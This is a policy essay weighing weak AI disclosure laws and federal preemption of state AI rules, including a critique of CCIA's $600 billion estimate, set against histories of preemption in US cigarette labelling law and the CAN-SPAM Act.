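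Groups such as ControlAI, PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want to ban or halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. A disclosure law falls far short of that, but they need not oppose one. Someone who rejects incremental laws altogether has to believe that a weak law makes a strong one less likely, and that this harm outweighs the weak law's benefits.

### The risk of getting no law

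California's experience is the main argument against holding out for stronger rules. In 2024, 165 companies and organizations registered opposition to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. A year later, the Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* judged SB 53 more likely to become law, in part because it imposed only transparency requirements. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called the new bill "watered-down", but its weakness helped it become law. If supporters had insisted on liability and audits, California might well have ended 2025 with no frontier AI law.

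The strength of this reply depends on how much a weak law reduces the chance of a strong one. Suppose a testing law would be worth 100 points to its supporters and a disclosure law 10. If they refuse the disclosure law, they have a 30 percent chance of a testing law later, which is worth 30 points. If they accept it, they get 10 points for certain and some chance of gaining the other 90. Accepting is better unless it cuts the chance of a testing law below about 22 percent.

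If the disclosure law is worth only 2 points, however, a fall in the chance of stronger regulation from 30 percent to 28 is enough to make it a net loss. People who think SB 53 does almost nothing can therefore conclude that it was a mistake even if it reduced that chance only slightly. Nobody has measured this effect for AI.

The reply is much weaker against Carson and Steinhauser. Rejecting a weak state bill may leave a state with no law, but defeating a federal bill because of its preemption clause leaves the laws of California, New York and Illinois in force, and legislators there can still strengthen them. The country does lose whatever the federal bill would have added, such as the June draft's higher penalties.

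## The case for one national standard that states may not exceed

Most technology companies and many free-market groups want the federal ceiling that Carson warned against. Some mainly want to avoid the cost of obeying fifty sets of rules. Others expect any AI rule to lead to stricter ones and want Congress to stop the states before that happens.

### One market, one rule

A developer spends heavily to train a single model and sells it in every state. If states write different rules, the developer may have to repeat the same compliance work or build several versions of its product. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which according to CFO Dive lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, has made this argument in Congress and in state capitals.

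CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, repeated the case for one national standard at a panel in Washington on December 1, 2026. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Schruers pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they may collect or keep to do so. He also worried that states would define AI products differently, and that the cost would fall hardest on small businesses.

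Differing state laws hurt small firms more because they have fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork. Firms may not be able to avoid that cost by following only the strictest law, according to Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In a passage quoted in Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026), she notes that state privacy laws follow different models, so a company that meets the most restrictive one may still break another.

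Truth on the Market supports the point with a 2022 study, which found that 33 percent fewer new apps than expected entered the European market after the European Union adopted its privacy regulation, the GDPR. It also cites an estimate that California's privacy law cost companies $55 billion. But these figures measure the burden of strict rules, not of conflicting ones. The GDPR is a single regulation for the whole European Union, and an equally demanding national AI law could keep out just as many startups.

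The small-firm argument is also weak against SB 53, because the law's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It is stronger against laws on chatbots or on AI in education and therapy. Megan Stokes, CCIA's state director, mentioned all of these when she warned that conflicting laws would hurt startups, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*.

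Another complaint is that one large state can set policy for the whole country. *AI Policy Contagion*, from the free-market think tank R Street, singles out California and New York. If California passed the Testing Act imagined earlier, developers there would probably delay releases everywhere, and people in Texas would wait thirty days because of a law that none of their representatives had voted on. R Street also argues that catastrophic risks, such as AI help with biological weapons, should be left to federal policymakers because they have more information and the necessary security clearances.

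These are good reasons for Congress to pass a law on catastrophic risk, but they do not by themselves justify a ceiling, because a federal floor would also protect the whole country. The case for a ceiling depends on the harm that a stricter state does to people outside it. The Texans' wait is one such harm, although they would also benefit if the tests caught a dangerous model.

According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025), differences between state laws are not usually enough to justify preemption. The industry must also form a national market, in which economies of scale outweigh the benefits of local choice. Unlike the use of AI in a state's own schools, frontier models come close to meeting that test, because a developer gains a great deal from selling the same model everywhere.

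### How CCIA reached $600 billion

In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that displacing state AI rules would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, with $39 billion coming from cheaper contracts and $561 billion from added tax revenue.

For the contracts, Wagener started from the roughly $1.3 trillion that the government would spend on professional services over ten years. CCIA's own research had found that workers who use AI are 15 percent more productive. He then assumed that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20 percent:

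0.20 × 0.15 = 3 percent more productivity

0.03 × $1.3 trillion = $39 billion

The calculation works only if another 20 percent of all workers start using AI. If half of all workers would have used it anyway, a 20 percent increase in adoption would add only 10 percent of the workforce and halve the saving.

The tax estimate has a more serious problem. Wagener used a forecast by Penn Wharton, a budget research group at the University of Pennsylvania, which projected that AI would raise American output by 1.5 percent by 2035, or about $660 billion a year. He assumed that the gain would build up over the decade and that the Treasury would collect 17.3 percent of it.

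The forecast is of AI's effect, but Wagener credited the entire gain to preemption, which would be right only if AI added nothing to output through 2035 as long as states kept their laws. Elsewhere he claimed only that state rules would push "most" of the benefits beyond the ten-year period, but he gave no measurement to support that either. If preemption produced a tenth of the gain, the added revenue would be about $56 billion.

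Wagener called his total conservative because he used the lowest of four leading forecasts of AI's economic effect. That is a reasonable precaution against overestimating the effect, but it doesn't show how much of the gain depends on preemption.

He had published a much lower estimate six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025).

| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
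|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain for workers using AI | 25 percent | 15 percent |
| Assumed increase in adoption from preemption | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| Savings on contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Added national output | $120 billion every year | $47 billion in 2026, rising to $659 billion in 2035 |
| Added tax revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | Up to $269 billion | $600 billion |

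The total more than doubled because Wagener used a different growth forecast and let the gains accumulate. In both versions, he neither estimated how much any existing state law slows AI adoption nor subtracted the value of any harm that state laws prevent. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) also cautions that the $600 billion depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. State rules may slow AI down, but the estimate is not good evidence of how much.

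### Higgs's ratchet

Critics who fear that modest AI rules will grow often draw on the economic historian Robert Higgs. In *Crisis and Leviathan*, first published in 1987, Higgs (2012) argues that the American government grew mainly through wars and depressions. In a crisis, officials take powers that the public would normally refuse them. They give up only some of these powers afterward, so the next expansion starts from a higher level.

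The government modeled the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, which lent money during the Great Depression, on the War Finance Corporation of the First World War. Experience of such measures also changed what people thought government should do, and Higgs considers this change in ideology essential. During the depression of the 1890s, when unemployment reached 18 percent, President Grover Cleveland refused demands for federal relief because he believed the Constitution left such matters to local governments and private charity.

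Higgs's account overlaps with the theory of policy feedback, so people who want strict AI laws and people who fear them can agree that a first law makes a second more likely. Higgs differs from that theory in giving crises the main role and expecting a partial retreat after each one.

Mises Wire's *Beyond Crisis* applies the theory directly to AI, warning that fears about lost jobs and moral dilemmas could cause rules to accumulate and hold back innovation. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute similarly argues that if the Trump administration abandons its light-touch approach now, it will probably impose harsher rules when more powerful models arrive. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, argues more broadly that fear of new technologies produces laws that entrench established companies and become outdated. It recommends relying on the common law, which judges develop case by case.

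Crises may not explain so much of government growth. Econlib (2014) quotes economist Tyler Cowen's objection that Sweden avoided both world wars and had a relatively mild depression in the 1930s, yet developed one of the largest governments in the rich world. If governments grow without crises, preventing a panicked response to AI may not prevent stricter rules.

Lawmakers have also clearly retreated on AI at least once. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems, and legislators then spent two years trying to delay and weaken it. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notices to the public. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports a complaint by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) that the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements.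 But the original law had never taken effect, so few officials or businesses depended on it. Its replacement is therefore weak evidence of how easily a state could repeal a law after years of enforcement.

Higgs's theory also poses a problem for supporters of a national standard, because a federal rule passed in a panic would be as hard to remove as a state one and would bind the entire country. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* opposes a single national rule partly for this reason, predicting that it would preserve officials' early misconceptions about AI long after experience had discredited them. The article instead urges Congress to bar states from restricting the training and deployment of AI, while giving federal agencies no new powers over it. This would be what Nash calls null preemption.

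Schruers, by contrast, told the December panel that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective." He described his goal as a consistent standard that companies could follow in every state. The two camps can work together against state laws, but they want Congress to do opposite things once those laws are gone.

### A strong national rule, or faster states

Some supporters of state AI laws would prefer a national rule if it were strong enough. Daniel Didech, an Illinois state representative, told Capitol News Illinois that robust federal regulation of catastrophic AI risk would be better than 50 different state laws. He said states had acted because the federal government had not.

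Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, set out a version of this view at the December panel. He wanted Congress to write the strongest state protections into federal law. Ordinary conflict preemption could then override any state rule that directly contradicted the federal one. States would have less reason to add requirements, so companies might get much of the uniformity they want. But they would get it at the level of the strictest state, and states could still go further.

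The governors have also accepted part of the argument for uniformity. In November, the National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) announced principles developed through a council led by two Democratic and two Republican governors. According to Stanciuc's *'Humans must stay in control'* (2026), the governors want the federal government to address national and international risks from AI development, while states protect their residents and govern how people use AI. They do not want federal and state rules to duplicate or contradict each other, or to favor large companies over small ones. But they urged Congress to be careful about overriding state laws.

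Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, proposed a similar division of work at the December panel. He would have Congress handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and states handle children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. But he objected to a three-year ban on state rules in a pending House bill, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

Fiefia also plans to reintroduce a Utah bill on safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblowers, which covers much of the same ground as a federal frontier law. The plan fits his view that states have to act while Congress does not, but it also shows why companies doubt that a voluntary division of labor would hold.

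Recent events give some support to the argument about speed. In *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*, Sloan (2026) counted five governors who had issued executive orders or taken other steps on AI standards in the previous month. Congress had left Washington until after the midterm elections without addressing AI. At the December panel, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, and Schruers questioned how comprehensive any new law would be. Representative Jay Obernolte was more hopeful. He said in November that Congress could pass a bipartisan bill by the end of 2026, according to Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026).

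However, states that act quickly do not always act well. Colorado's legislature passed an AI law early and then spent two years trying to undo it.

### Do state rules conflict, and would Congress update its own?

The dispute rests partly on two factual claims that later evidence can test. One is that state AI rules conflict. Strictly speaking, two laws conflict only if obeying one means breaking the other. Illinois, for example, requires annual outside audits of frontier developers, and California's SB 53 does not, but a developer that hires an auditor to satisfy Illinois breaks no rule in California. The audit does add to the developer's costs, but so would an audit required by Congress.

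How companies respond to state AI laws would be better evidence of whether those laws conflict than the number of bills. If developers publish one safety framework that satisfies California, New York and Illinois, the three states' laws are probably compatible. If they withdraw products from a state because they cannot obey both its law and another state's, as Schruers fears will happen with some services, the case for uniformity becomes much stronger. CCIA counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced and 131 enacted in 2025, but the underlying data stop on July 10, before any state had a frontier AI law, and don't show how many of the enacted laws are incompatible.

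The other claim is that Congress would keep a national standard up to date. ARI doubts this. The claim can be tested against how long Congress has taken to amend similar standards in other industries, and what states did in the meantime where they were free to act.

A sunset clause does not guarantee a national standard, because Congress can extend a temporary ban on state laws without ever writing the promised standard. In the *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), market-oriented groups led by Americans for Prosperity asked for temporary preemption while Congress worked on a lasting national approach. Americans for Tax Reform's *ATR Backs Senate Commerce's AI Moratorium* cites the Internet Tax Freedom Act as a model for AI preemption. Congress passed that act in 1998 as a three-year moratorium on certain state internet taxes, extended it several times and made it permanent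 in 2016.

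## Cigarette labelling law, 1965 to today

Federal cigarette law also began with a temporary bar on stricter rules. In 1965 Congress required a mild health warning on every pack and barred any government from requiring one in advertisements until mid-1969. When that bar expired, Congress banned cigarette commercials on television and radio, but it also ended the states' power to regulate other cigarette advertising for health reasons. People who expect weak laws to lead to strong ones can cite the broadcast ban, while their critics can cite the forty years that passed before the states recovered even part of that power.

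The table marks a step as tightening if it put new burdens on cigarette companies or opened a way to impose them, and as blocking if it closed off a way to impose them.

| Year | Step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Federal Trade Commission issues a rule requiring strong warnings on packs and in advertisements | Tightening, but the rule never took effect |
| 1965 | Congress requires a mild pack warning and bars other warnings | Both |
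| 1967 | Federal Communications Commission makes broadcasters air anti-smoking messages | Tightening |
| 1970 | Congress bans broadcast advertising and bars state advertising rules | Both |
| 1972 | Federal Trade Commission settlement puts warnings in advertisements | Tightening |
| 1984 | Congress requires four rotating warnings | Tightening |
| 1992 | *Cipollone* bars some injury claims and allows others | Both |
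| 1998 | Settlement between the states and the cigarette companies | Tightening |
| 2000 | *Brown & Williamson* denies the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco | Blocking |
| 2001 | *Lorillard* strikes down state limits on outdoor advertising | Blocking |
| 2008 | *Altria* allows fraud claims over "light" cigarettes | Tightening |
| 2009 | Congress gives the Food and Drug Administration authority and loosens the bar on states | Tightening, with some bars kept |
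| 2012–2026 | Courts stop graphic warnings | Blocking |

### A mild warning in place of a stronger one

In January 1964 a committee advising the Surgeon General, the head of the US Public Health Service, reported that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men. A week later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, announced that it would require health warnings. *Actions of the Congress and the Federal Government on Smoking and Health* (Klebe, 1979) describes the rule the FTC issued that June, under which, from July 1965, a company that sold or advertised cigarettes without a health warning would have broken federal law. The FTC wanted to warn smokers that cigarettes could cause death from cancer.

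A House committee asked the FTC to wait while Congress studied the subject, and the FTC agreed. The industry's lobbyist was Earle Clements, a former senator and one of President Lyndon Johnson's most trusted Senate aides. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, Clements saw that some warning was unavoidable and urged the six major manufacturers to ask Congress for one. He expected elected politicians to accept a weaker label than the FTC would. This was defensive preemption, although the rule the companies feared came from a federal agency rather than a state.

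The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965 required every pack to carry the warning "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". It barred federal agencies, states and cities from requiring any other health statement on packs, with no end date. It also barred them from requiring health statements in advertisements until July 1, 1969. The House had wanted the restriction on advertising requirements to be permanent and the Senate had wanted three years, so they compromised on a date and agreed to revisit the subject before then.

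Some members of Congress urged Johnson to veto the bill, writing that it protected "only the cigarette industry", but he signed it. The journalist Elizabeth Drew called the law "an unabashed act to protect private industry" in the *Atlantic Monthly* that year.

Drew's description fits the result, since Congress did stop the FTC's stronger warning, but the FTC's rule might not have survived a lawsuit anyway. Cigarette makers disputed the agency's power to issue binding rules for a whole industry, and the courts did not settle that question in the FTC's favor until 1973.

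### Pressure while the bar lasted

In 1967 and 1968, members of Congress proposed tougher labels, limits on cigarette length and a tax based on tar and nicotine, but Klebe records that none of these bills became law. On that evidence alone, the 1965 Act looks like the limit of what Congress would pass.

But the Act also required the FTC and the federal health department to report to Congress every year. In its 1967 report, the FTC found "virtually no evidence" that the pack warning had had any significant effect. In 1968 it recommended that Congress ban cigarette commercials or limit their hours and number. Supporters of SB 53 similarly hope that a weak law will produce the evidence that it is too weak. The FTC, though, had wanted stronger rules from the start, and the reports gave it a regular occasion to ask for them.

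In January 1967 John Banzhaf, a young lawyer, complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, that stations ran cigarette commercials without telling viewers about the dangers of smoking. The FCC's fairness doctrine required stations to present both sides of controversial public issues. In June the FCC ruled that stations running cigarette commercials must give "a significant amount of time" to the case against smoking, though not equal time. The 1965 Act did not prevent this, because it covered statements in the advertisements and the anti-smoking messages were separate broadcasts.

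A federal appeals court upheld the ruling in 1968. Banzhaf left his law firm, which had Philip Morris as a client, and founded Action on Smoking and Health. According to Time's *Cigarettes and Society* (1969), the group monitored radio and television to check that stations ran the messages.

### The bargain of 1969 and 1970

Anyone who wanted warnings in cigarette advertisements needed a new law until the expiry date in July 1969, after which the industry needed one to prevent them. This was because the U.S. Congress (1965) had left the FTC with whatever authority it had before the Act.

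To prepare for the date, the FCC proposed in February 1969 to ban cigarette commercials, and the FTC proposed in May that every cigarette advertisement warn of death from cancer, heart disease and other illnesses. A 1979 article published by the Cato Institute describes the two agencies as the leaders of the anti-smoking coalition.

The tobacco industry had plenty of notice that restrictive laws might come. A late-1960s commentary, reproduced in the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Smoking and health a potpourri of industry thought* (2025), said manufacturers might escape such laws in the coming year but described the prospects for 1969 as "far less optimistic".

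The tobacco industry's allies first tried to renew the bar on federal agencies taking stronger measures on cigarette advertising. In June 1969 the House passed a bill that would have strengthened the pack warning but extended the bar for another six years. But by then opposition to cigarettes had grown in Congress, and Time magazine reported that the industry had few staunch supporters outside the big tobacco states.

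In July the chairman of Philip Morris, Joseph Cullman, told a Senate subcommittee that the manufacturers would leave television and radio by September 1970. The companies stood to benefit from leaving, although Time's *Tobacco* called it a "nearly unconditional surrender". The FTC's chairman offered to suspend his agency's push for warnings in advertisements until 1971 if the commercials stopped. Since the manufacturers would all leave together, none would lose customers to a rival still advertising on the air. Broadcasters bore much of the cost. Time's *The Rising Battle over Cigarette Advertising* put the networks' potential loss at about $200 million, or 11 percent of their revenue, and expected manufacturers to put some of the money into other media, coupons and contests.

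President Richard Nixon signed the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act on April 1, 1970. It had four main parts:

- The pack warning became "Warning: The Surgeon General Has Determined That Cigarette Smoking Is Dangerous to Your Health".
- Cigarette commercials became illegal on television and radio after January 1, 1971.
- The FTC could not require warnings in other advertising until July 1971, and had to notify Congress first.
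- States and cities lost the power to regulate cigarette advertising for health reasons, with no end date.

The new bar on states was much wider than the one it replaced. The 1965 Act had only stopped states from requiring a health statement in advertisements, so a state could probably still have banned cigarette billboards near schools. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-222* (1970) barred any state "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" in the advertising or promotion of properly labelled cigarettes. According to a note in the U.S. Code's *Preemption* (2019), Congress also backdated the new clause to July 1, 1969, the day the old bar expired, so no state could use the nine-month gap between the two bars to set its own rule.

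In December 1970 the FCC ruled that, with the end of cigarette commercials, stations no longer had to run anti-smoking messages in response, though they could continue to do so as a public service. The messages soon became rare. *The Cigarette Scandal* (Washington Monthly, 1976) describes the writer's shock at seeing one again.

Cigarette consumption per adult fell between 1967 and 1970, when the anti-smoking messages were on the air, and rose slightly over the next three years. This suggests that losing the messages may have increased smoking more than ending the commercials reduced it. If so, the most famous tightening of American tobacco law at first made policy less effective. But a few years of national figures are not enough to separate the effect of the messages from the effects of news coverage, prices and the advertising that companies moved elsewhere.

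Once the bar on its own advertising rules expired, the FTC again pursued warnings in advertisements. The six major manufacturers accepted them in a 1972 settlement, eight years after the agency's first rule, according to a 1985 FTC staff paper. In 1984 Congress replaced the single warning with four rotating ones, which named specific dangers such as lung cancer, heart disease and harm to unborn children, but it kept the bar on state advertising rules.

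### How the Supreme Court read the bars

The 1970 Act did not mention lawsuits by smokers. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc* (1992), the family of Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey smoker who had died of lung cancer, argued that the company could be sued even though it had put the federal warning on its packs. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the 1965 Act did not bar any such claim. It reasoned that the Act was meant to prevent conflicting "regulations", a word that more naturally refers to rules made by legislatures and agencies than to damages awarded by courts.

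The wider wording of 1970 produced a different result. Four justices, led by John Paul Stevens, concluded that a jury award could amount to a state "requirement" if it punished a company for failing to say more about health in its advertising. They went through the claims one at a time:

| Claim | Result for conduct after the 1970 wording took effect |
|---|---|
| Advertisements should have carried more or clearer warnings | Barred |
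| Advertisements played down the federal warning | Barred |
| The company broke an express promise about its cigarettes | Allowed |
| The company lied about a material fact | Allowed |
| The company conspired to mislead the public about health | Allowed |
| The company was careless in testing or research, apart from its advertising | Allowed |

Three other justices would have allowed all the claims, and two would have barred more of them, so the narrow middle position decided the case. Until then, the scope of the 1970 clause had been unsettled for twenty-two years. The pack warning also helped companies with juries, because they could argue that smokers had known the risk. Before the case reached the Supreme Court, a jury had found Cipollone 80 percent responsible.

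In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that existing tobacco laws prevented the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from regulating cigarettes, even though those laws did not regulate the agency itself. The FDA had claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, on the theory that nicotine was a drug and a cigarette was a device for delivering it. The Court reasoned that the FDA could allow only safe drugs and devices, so it would have to ban cigarettes if it had authority over them. Yet Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965, all of which assumed that cigarettes would stay on sale. The Court concluded that Congress had created a separate system for tobacco and had left the FDA out of it.

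The dissenting justices replied that nicotine fitted the legal definition of a drug and that none of the later statutes removed the FDA's authority over cigarettes. If the majority was right, a modest law can limit further regulation even without a preemption clause, because courts may read it as Congress's complete answer to a problem. An AI disclosure law could have the same effect if an agency later tried to regulate frontier models under an older, more general statute.

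A year later, *Lorillard v. Reilly* (2001) tested the bar on state advertising rules. Massachusetts had banned outdoor cigarette advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds. The state argued that it was regulating the location of advertisements, not their statements about health. The Court rejected this distinction 5–4, because Massachusetts wanted to keep children away from the advertisements for health reasons. It let the state keep its rule that shops put tobacco products out of customers' reach, because that rule regulated sales.

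In the last of these cases, *Altria v. Good* (2008), smokers in Maine accused Philip Morris of deceiving them by selling cigarettes as "light". They sued under a general state law against unfair business practices. Five justices held that the claim could go ahead because the duty not to deceive customers applies to every product and is not "based on smoking and health".

### Taxes, lawsuits and the 1998 settlement

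The federal bar covered labels, advertising and promotion. States could still tax cigarettes, and cities could still ban smoking in restaurants and workplaces, and both did so on a large scale. California voters raised the state's cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack in 1988 and spent part of the money on anti-smoking advertisements of the kind that broadcasters had once had to carry for free.

In 1994 Mississippi sued the cigarette companies to recover what it had spent on treating sick smokers. The suit weakened the companies' defense that smokers had known the risk, because taxpayers who had never smoked were paying the bills. Other states followed. In 1997 the companies and a group of state attorneys general agreed on a national settlement worth $368.5 billion, which would have included FDA regulation and limits on future lawsuits. The settlement needed an act of Congress, but the Senate's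 bill failed in June 1998.

Five months later the major companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, the other four having already settled separately. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to give up billboards, advertisements on public transport, cartoon characters and branded merchandise. The states' lawsuits had given them enough bargaining power to get restrictions by contract that their legislatures were not allowed to pass. Massachusetts, for example, got a billboard ban that it could not have imposed on its own, as *Lorillard* later confirmed.

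The settlement's yearly payments fall when cigarette sales fall, so states that came to rely on the money gained an interest in the companies' continued success.

### The 2009 Act and the missing graphic warnings

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 reversed *Brown & Williamson* and gave the FDA power to regulate tobacco products. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported it, while several competitors complained that limits on advertising would help it keep its lead. The Act stops the FDA from banning cigarettes altogether or requiring that their nicotine be reduced to zero.

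The 2009 Act also now lets states restrict the time, place and manner of cigarette advertising, but not its content. A rule like the one in *Lorillard* would therefore no longer conflict with federal labelling law, though the First Amendment might still block it. States also kept their power over sales. Tobacco Reporter's *Fourth Circuit Upholds N.C. Vape Product Directory Law* (2026) describes a recent example, in which vape companies failed to block a North Carolina law that bans the sale of products not on a state list. The appeals court ruled that the state was setting its own conditions for retail sales, as the 2009 Act allows.

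Stronger pack warnings have fared much worse. Congress wrote nine new warnings into the 2009 Act and ordered the FDA to add color pictures. Words and pictures together were to cover the top half of the front and back of every pack. Judge Willett (2026) recounts the later history in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration*.

The FDA issued its first rule requiring pictures in cigarette warnings in 2011. A federal appeals court in Washington struck it down in 2012 on free speech grounds, because the agency had not shown that the pictures would directly reduce smoking. After a delay of more than seven years, the FDA proposed a new rule and said that its purpose was to improve public understanding, not to change behavior. The Fifth Circuit accepted that purpose and held in 2024 that the new rule did not violate the First Amendment.

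Congress had listed nine warnings, but the second rule required eleven, and the FDA had written most of them itself. A district court in Texas postponed the rule, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the postponement on August 18, 2026. Judge Willett reasoned that the power to "adjust" the text of the nine warnings probably did not include adding two more. He also found that a delay would do little harm, partly because the FDA had said the rule was not meant to reduce smoking, the same argument that had saved it from the free speech challenge.

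A court in Georgia separately threw out the rule in 2025 because the FDA had not disclosed important data during the public comment period. That court thought the FDA could change the number of warnings, which put it at odds with the other court on the point that mattered most in Texas. An appeal of the Georgia ruling was before the Eleventh Circuit when the Fifth Circuit decided its case. No graphic warning has taken effect, and American packs still carry the written warnings that Congress adopted in 1984.

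The Fifth Circuit's ruling is preliminary, and the FDA could try again with the nine warnings in the statute. But the ruling shows a risk of writing detailed requirements into law. Congress chose the nine warnings to make packs more alarming, and the list then became an obstacle when the FDA wanted to revise it.

### How long each block lasted

| Blocked rule | How long | What ended the block |
|---|---|---|
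| FTC warnings in advertisements | 1965 to 1971 | The bars expired, and the FTC obtained a settlement in 1972 |
| State limits on the time and place of advertising | July 1969 to June 2009 | An act of Congress |
| FDA regulation of cigarettes | 2000 to 2009 | An act of Congress |
| State warnings on packs | January 1966 to the present | Still in force |
| Graphic warnings | 2012 to the present | Still blocked in August 2026 |

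The bars on state laws that had an expiry date were much shorter than most of the others. This supports making any federal limit on state AI laws temporary. But a temporary bar can be replaced by a stronger one, as happened with cigarettes when Congress let the industry give up its commercials in exchange for a lasting and much wider bar on state laws.

Anyone who argues that the 1965 Act led to stronger regulation has to explain which part of it did so. By the FTC's own account, the mild warning did very little. The yearly reports helped somewhat. The expiry date probably mattered most, since it forced the industry to bargain at a time when two agencies had stricter rules ready. The industry's allies in the House had tried to keep that date out of the law. Someone who wanted strong cigarette regulation in 1965 would have had good reason to oppose the Act as a whole and still fight hard for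 its expiry date.

The June 2026 House draft would bar state laws on AI model development for three years, slightly shorter than the first bar on cigarette advertising warnings. If Congress enacted it and then did nothing more, California, New York and Illinois would be in roughly the position of the FTC in 1969, with rules ready to apply. AI companies would then have a strong reason to seek a new law before the bar expired, and they might offer Congress a valuable concession in return for making it permanent.

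The slow pace of cigarette law is easier to defend than a similar pace would be for AI, because scientists had established the main harm of smoking by 1964 and the product changed little afterward. A forty-year bar on state rules could do more damage in AI, where the dangers are newer and the products change every few months. It could also do more good if the rules it blocked were mistaken.

### What smoking rates can show

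About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965, compared with about 11 percent in 2023. Federal preemption therefore did not prevent a large fall in smoking. This does not mean the labelling laws caused the fall, because taxes, smoke-free laws, lawsuits and public knowledge of the risks also changed over the same period.

Even the first drop in smoking is hard to interpret. U.S. News & World Report's *Smoking Scare What's Happened to It* (1965) found that many Americans had quit or tried to quit after the Surgeon General's report, but that in most cases the effect had apparently worn off within a year. Packs did not yet carry a federal warning. If one had appeared with the report in January 1964, people might have credited it with the drop or blamed it for the recovery.

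Comparisons with other countries help only a little. Canada has required graphic warnings since 2001, and its smoking rate has also fallen a long way, but its taxes and advertising laws differ from those in the United States too. Comparing similar American states with different pack warnings would be a better test, but Congress has required the same warnings in every state since 1966.

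## Federal preemption in spam, medical device and food law

Cigarette makers had one of the strongest lobbies in Washington, so their history may be a poor guide to preemption in general. Congress has also displaced state rules on spam, medical devices and genetically modified food. The federal spam law was much weaker than the California law it overrode, and Congress has barely strengthened it since. The device law was strict from the start and became stricter, but it took away many injured patients' right to sue. The food law was milder than Vermont's, though federal courts have since ordered parts of it tightened.

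### Spam

In California, a weak spam law led to a strict one. The state's first rules mainly required a label, such as "ADV:" in the subject line. Governor Gray Davis signed Senate Bill 186 on September 23, 2003. According to FindLaw's *California's New Aggressive Anti-Spam Law*, the bill replaced the labels with a consent rule, under which a company could not send an advertisement to a Californian who had not agreed to receive it, unless the two already did business.

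The new law also had strong penalties. According to Consumer Reports, which wanted the law adopted nationwide, violators faced $1,000 per email, up to $1 million per incident, and consumers could sue both the advertiser and the company that sent the message. The Assembly passed the final bill 71 to 7, according to Plural Policy's *SB 186* (2003).

Email marketers objected most to the private lawsuits. ClickZ's *California Spam Bill Turns Up Heat on Advertisers* cites an industry representative, Trevor Hughes, who said that one Utah law firm had brought more than a thousand suits under a similar provision, hoping for quick settlements. He feared that the problem would be much worse in California.

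California's SB 186 never took effect. On December 16, 2003, twelve weeks after Governor Davis signed it, President George W. Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act, which took effect on January 1, 2004, the day the California law was due to start. FindLaw's *Congressional Cure-All For Consumers' Clogged Inboxes* (2003), a lawyers' note, says the Act had so much industry support because it preempted state laws, including California's "alarmingly broad" one. The federal effort was already under way when Davis signed SB 186, as a Senate committee had approved a preemptive spam bill that summer, but the California law gave companies a strong reason to want the bill finished before January.

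CAN-SPAM lets a company email anyone until that person opts out. Its preemption clause, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, overrides any state rule that "expressly regulates the use of electronic mail to send commercial messages", except rules against "falsity or deception". A separate provision preserves general state laws on trespass, contracts, injury, fraud and computer crime.

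Most recipients also lost the right to sue over spam itself. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Passes Antispam Legislation* (2003) counted 23 states whose spam laws had let individuals sue, but CAN-SPAM lets only internet access providers bring private suits. An individual can still sue for trespass, for instance, but has to prove actual damage, which is hard to do for an unwanted email. About a dozen states had no spam law, though, and the federal opt-out gave their residents a new protection.

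The Ninth Circuit considered the exception for deception in *Gordon v. Virtumundo* (2009). James Gordon, who collected marketing emails in Washington State and sued the senders, complained that Virtumundo's "from" lines gave a topic, such as "CriminalJustice", followed by a web domain that did not include the company's name. The Washington State Attorney General's Office has argued that CAN-SPAM does not preempt the state's spam law because that law deals only with falsity and deception. The court disagreed in part. Virtumundo had registered the domains openly, so anyone could look up the owner, and Gordon admitted that the emails had not misled him. Requiring the company's name in the "from" line would have been a labelling rule, which Congress had preempted.

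Gordon also showed why marketers disliked private suits. His only income came from settlements with companies that had emailed him, and he refused to use spam filters because he wanted the emails as evidence.

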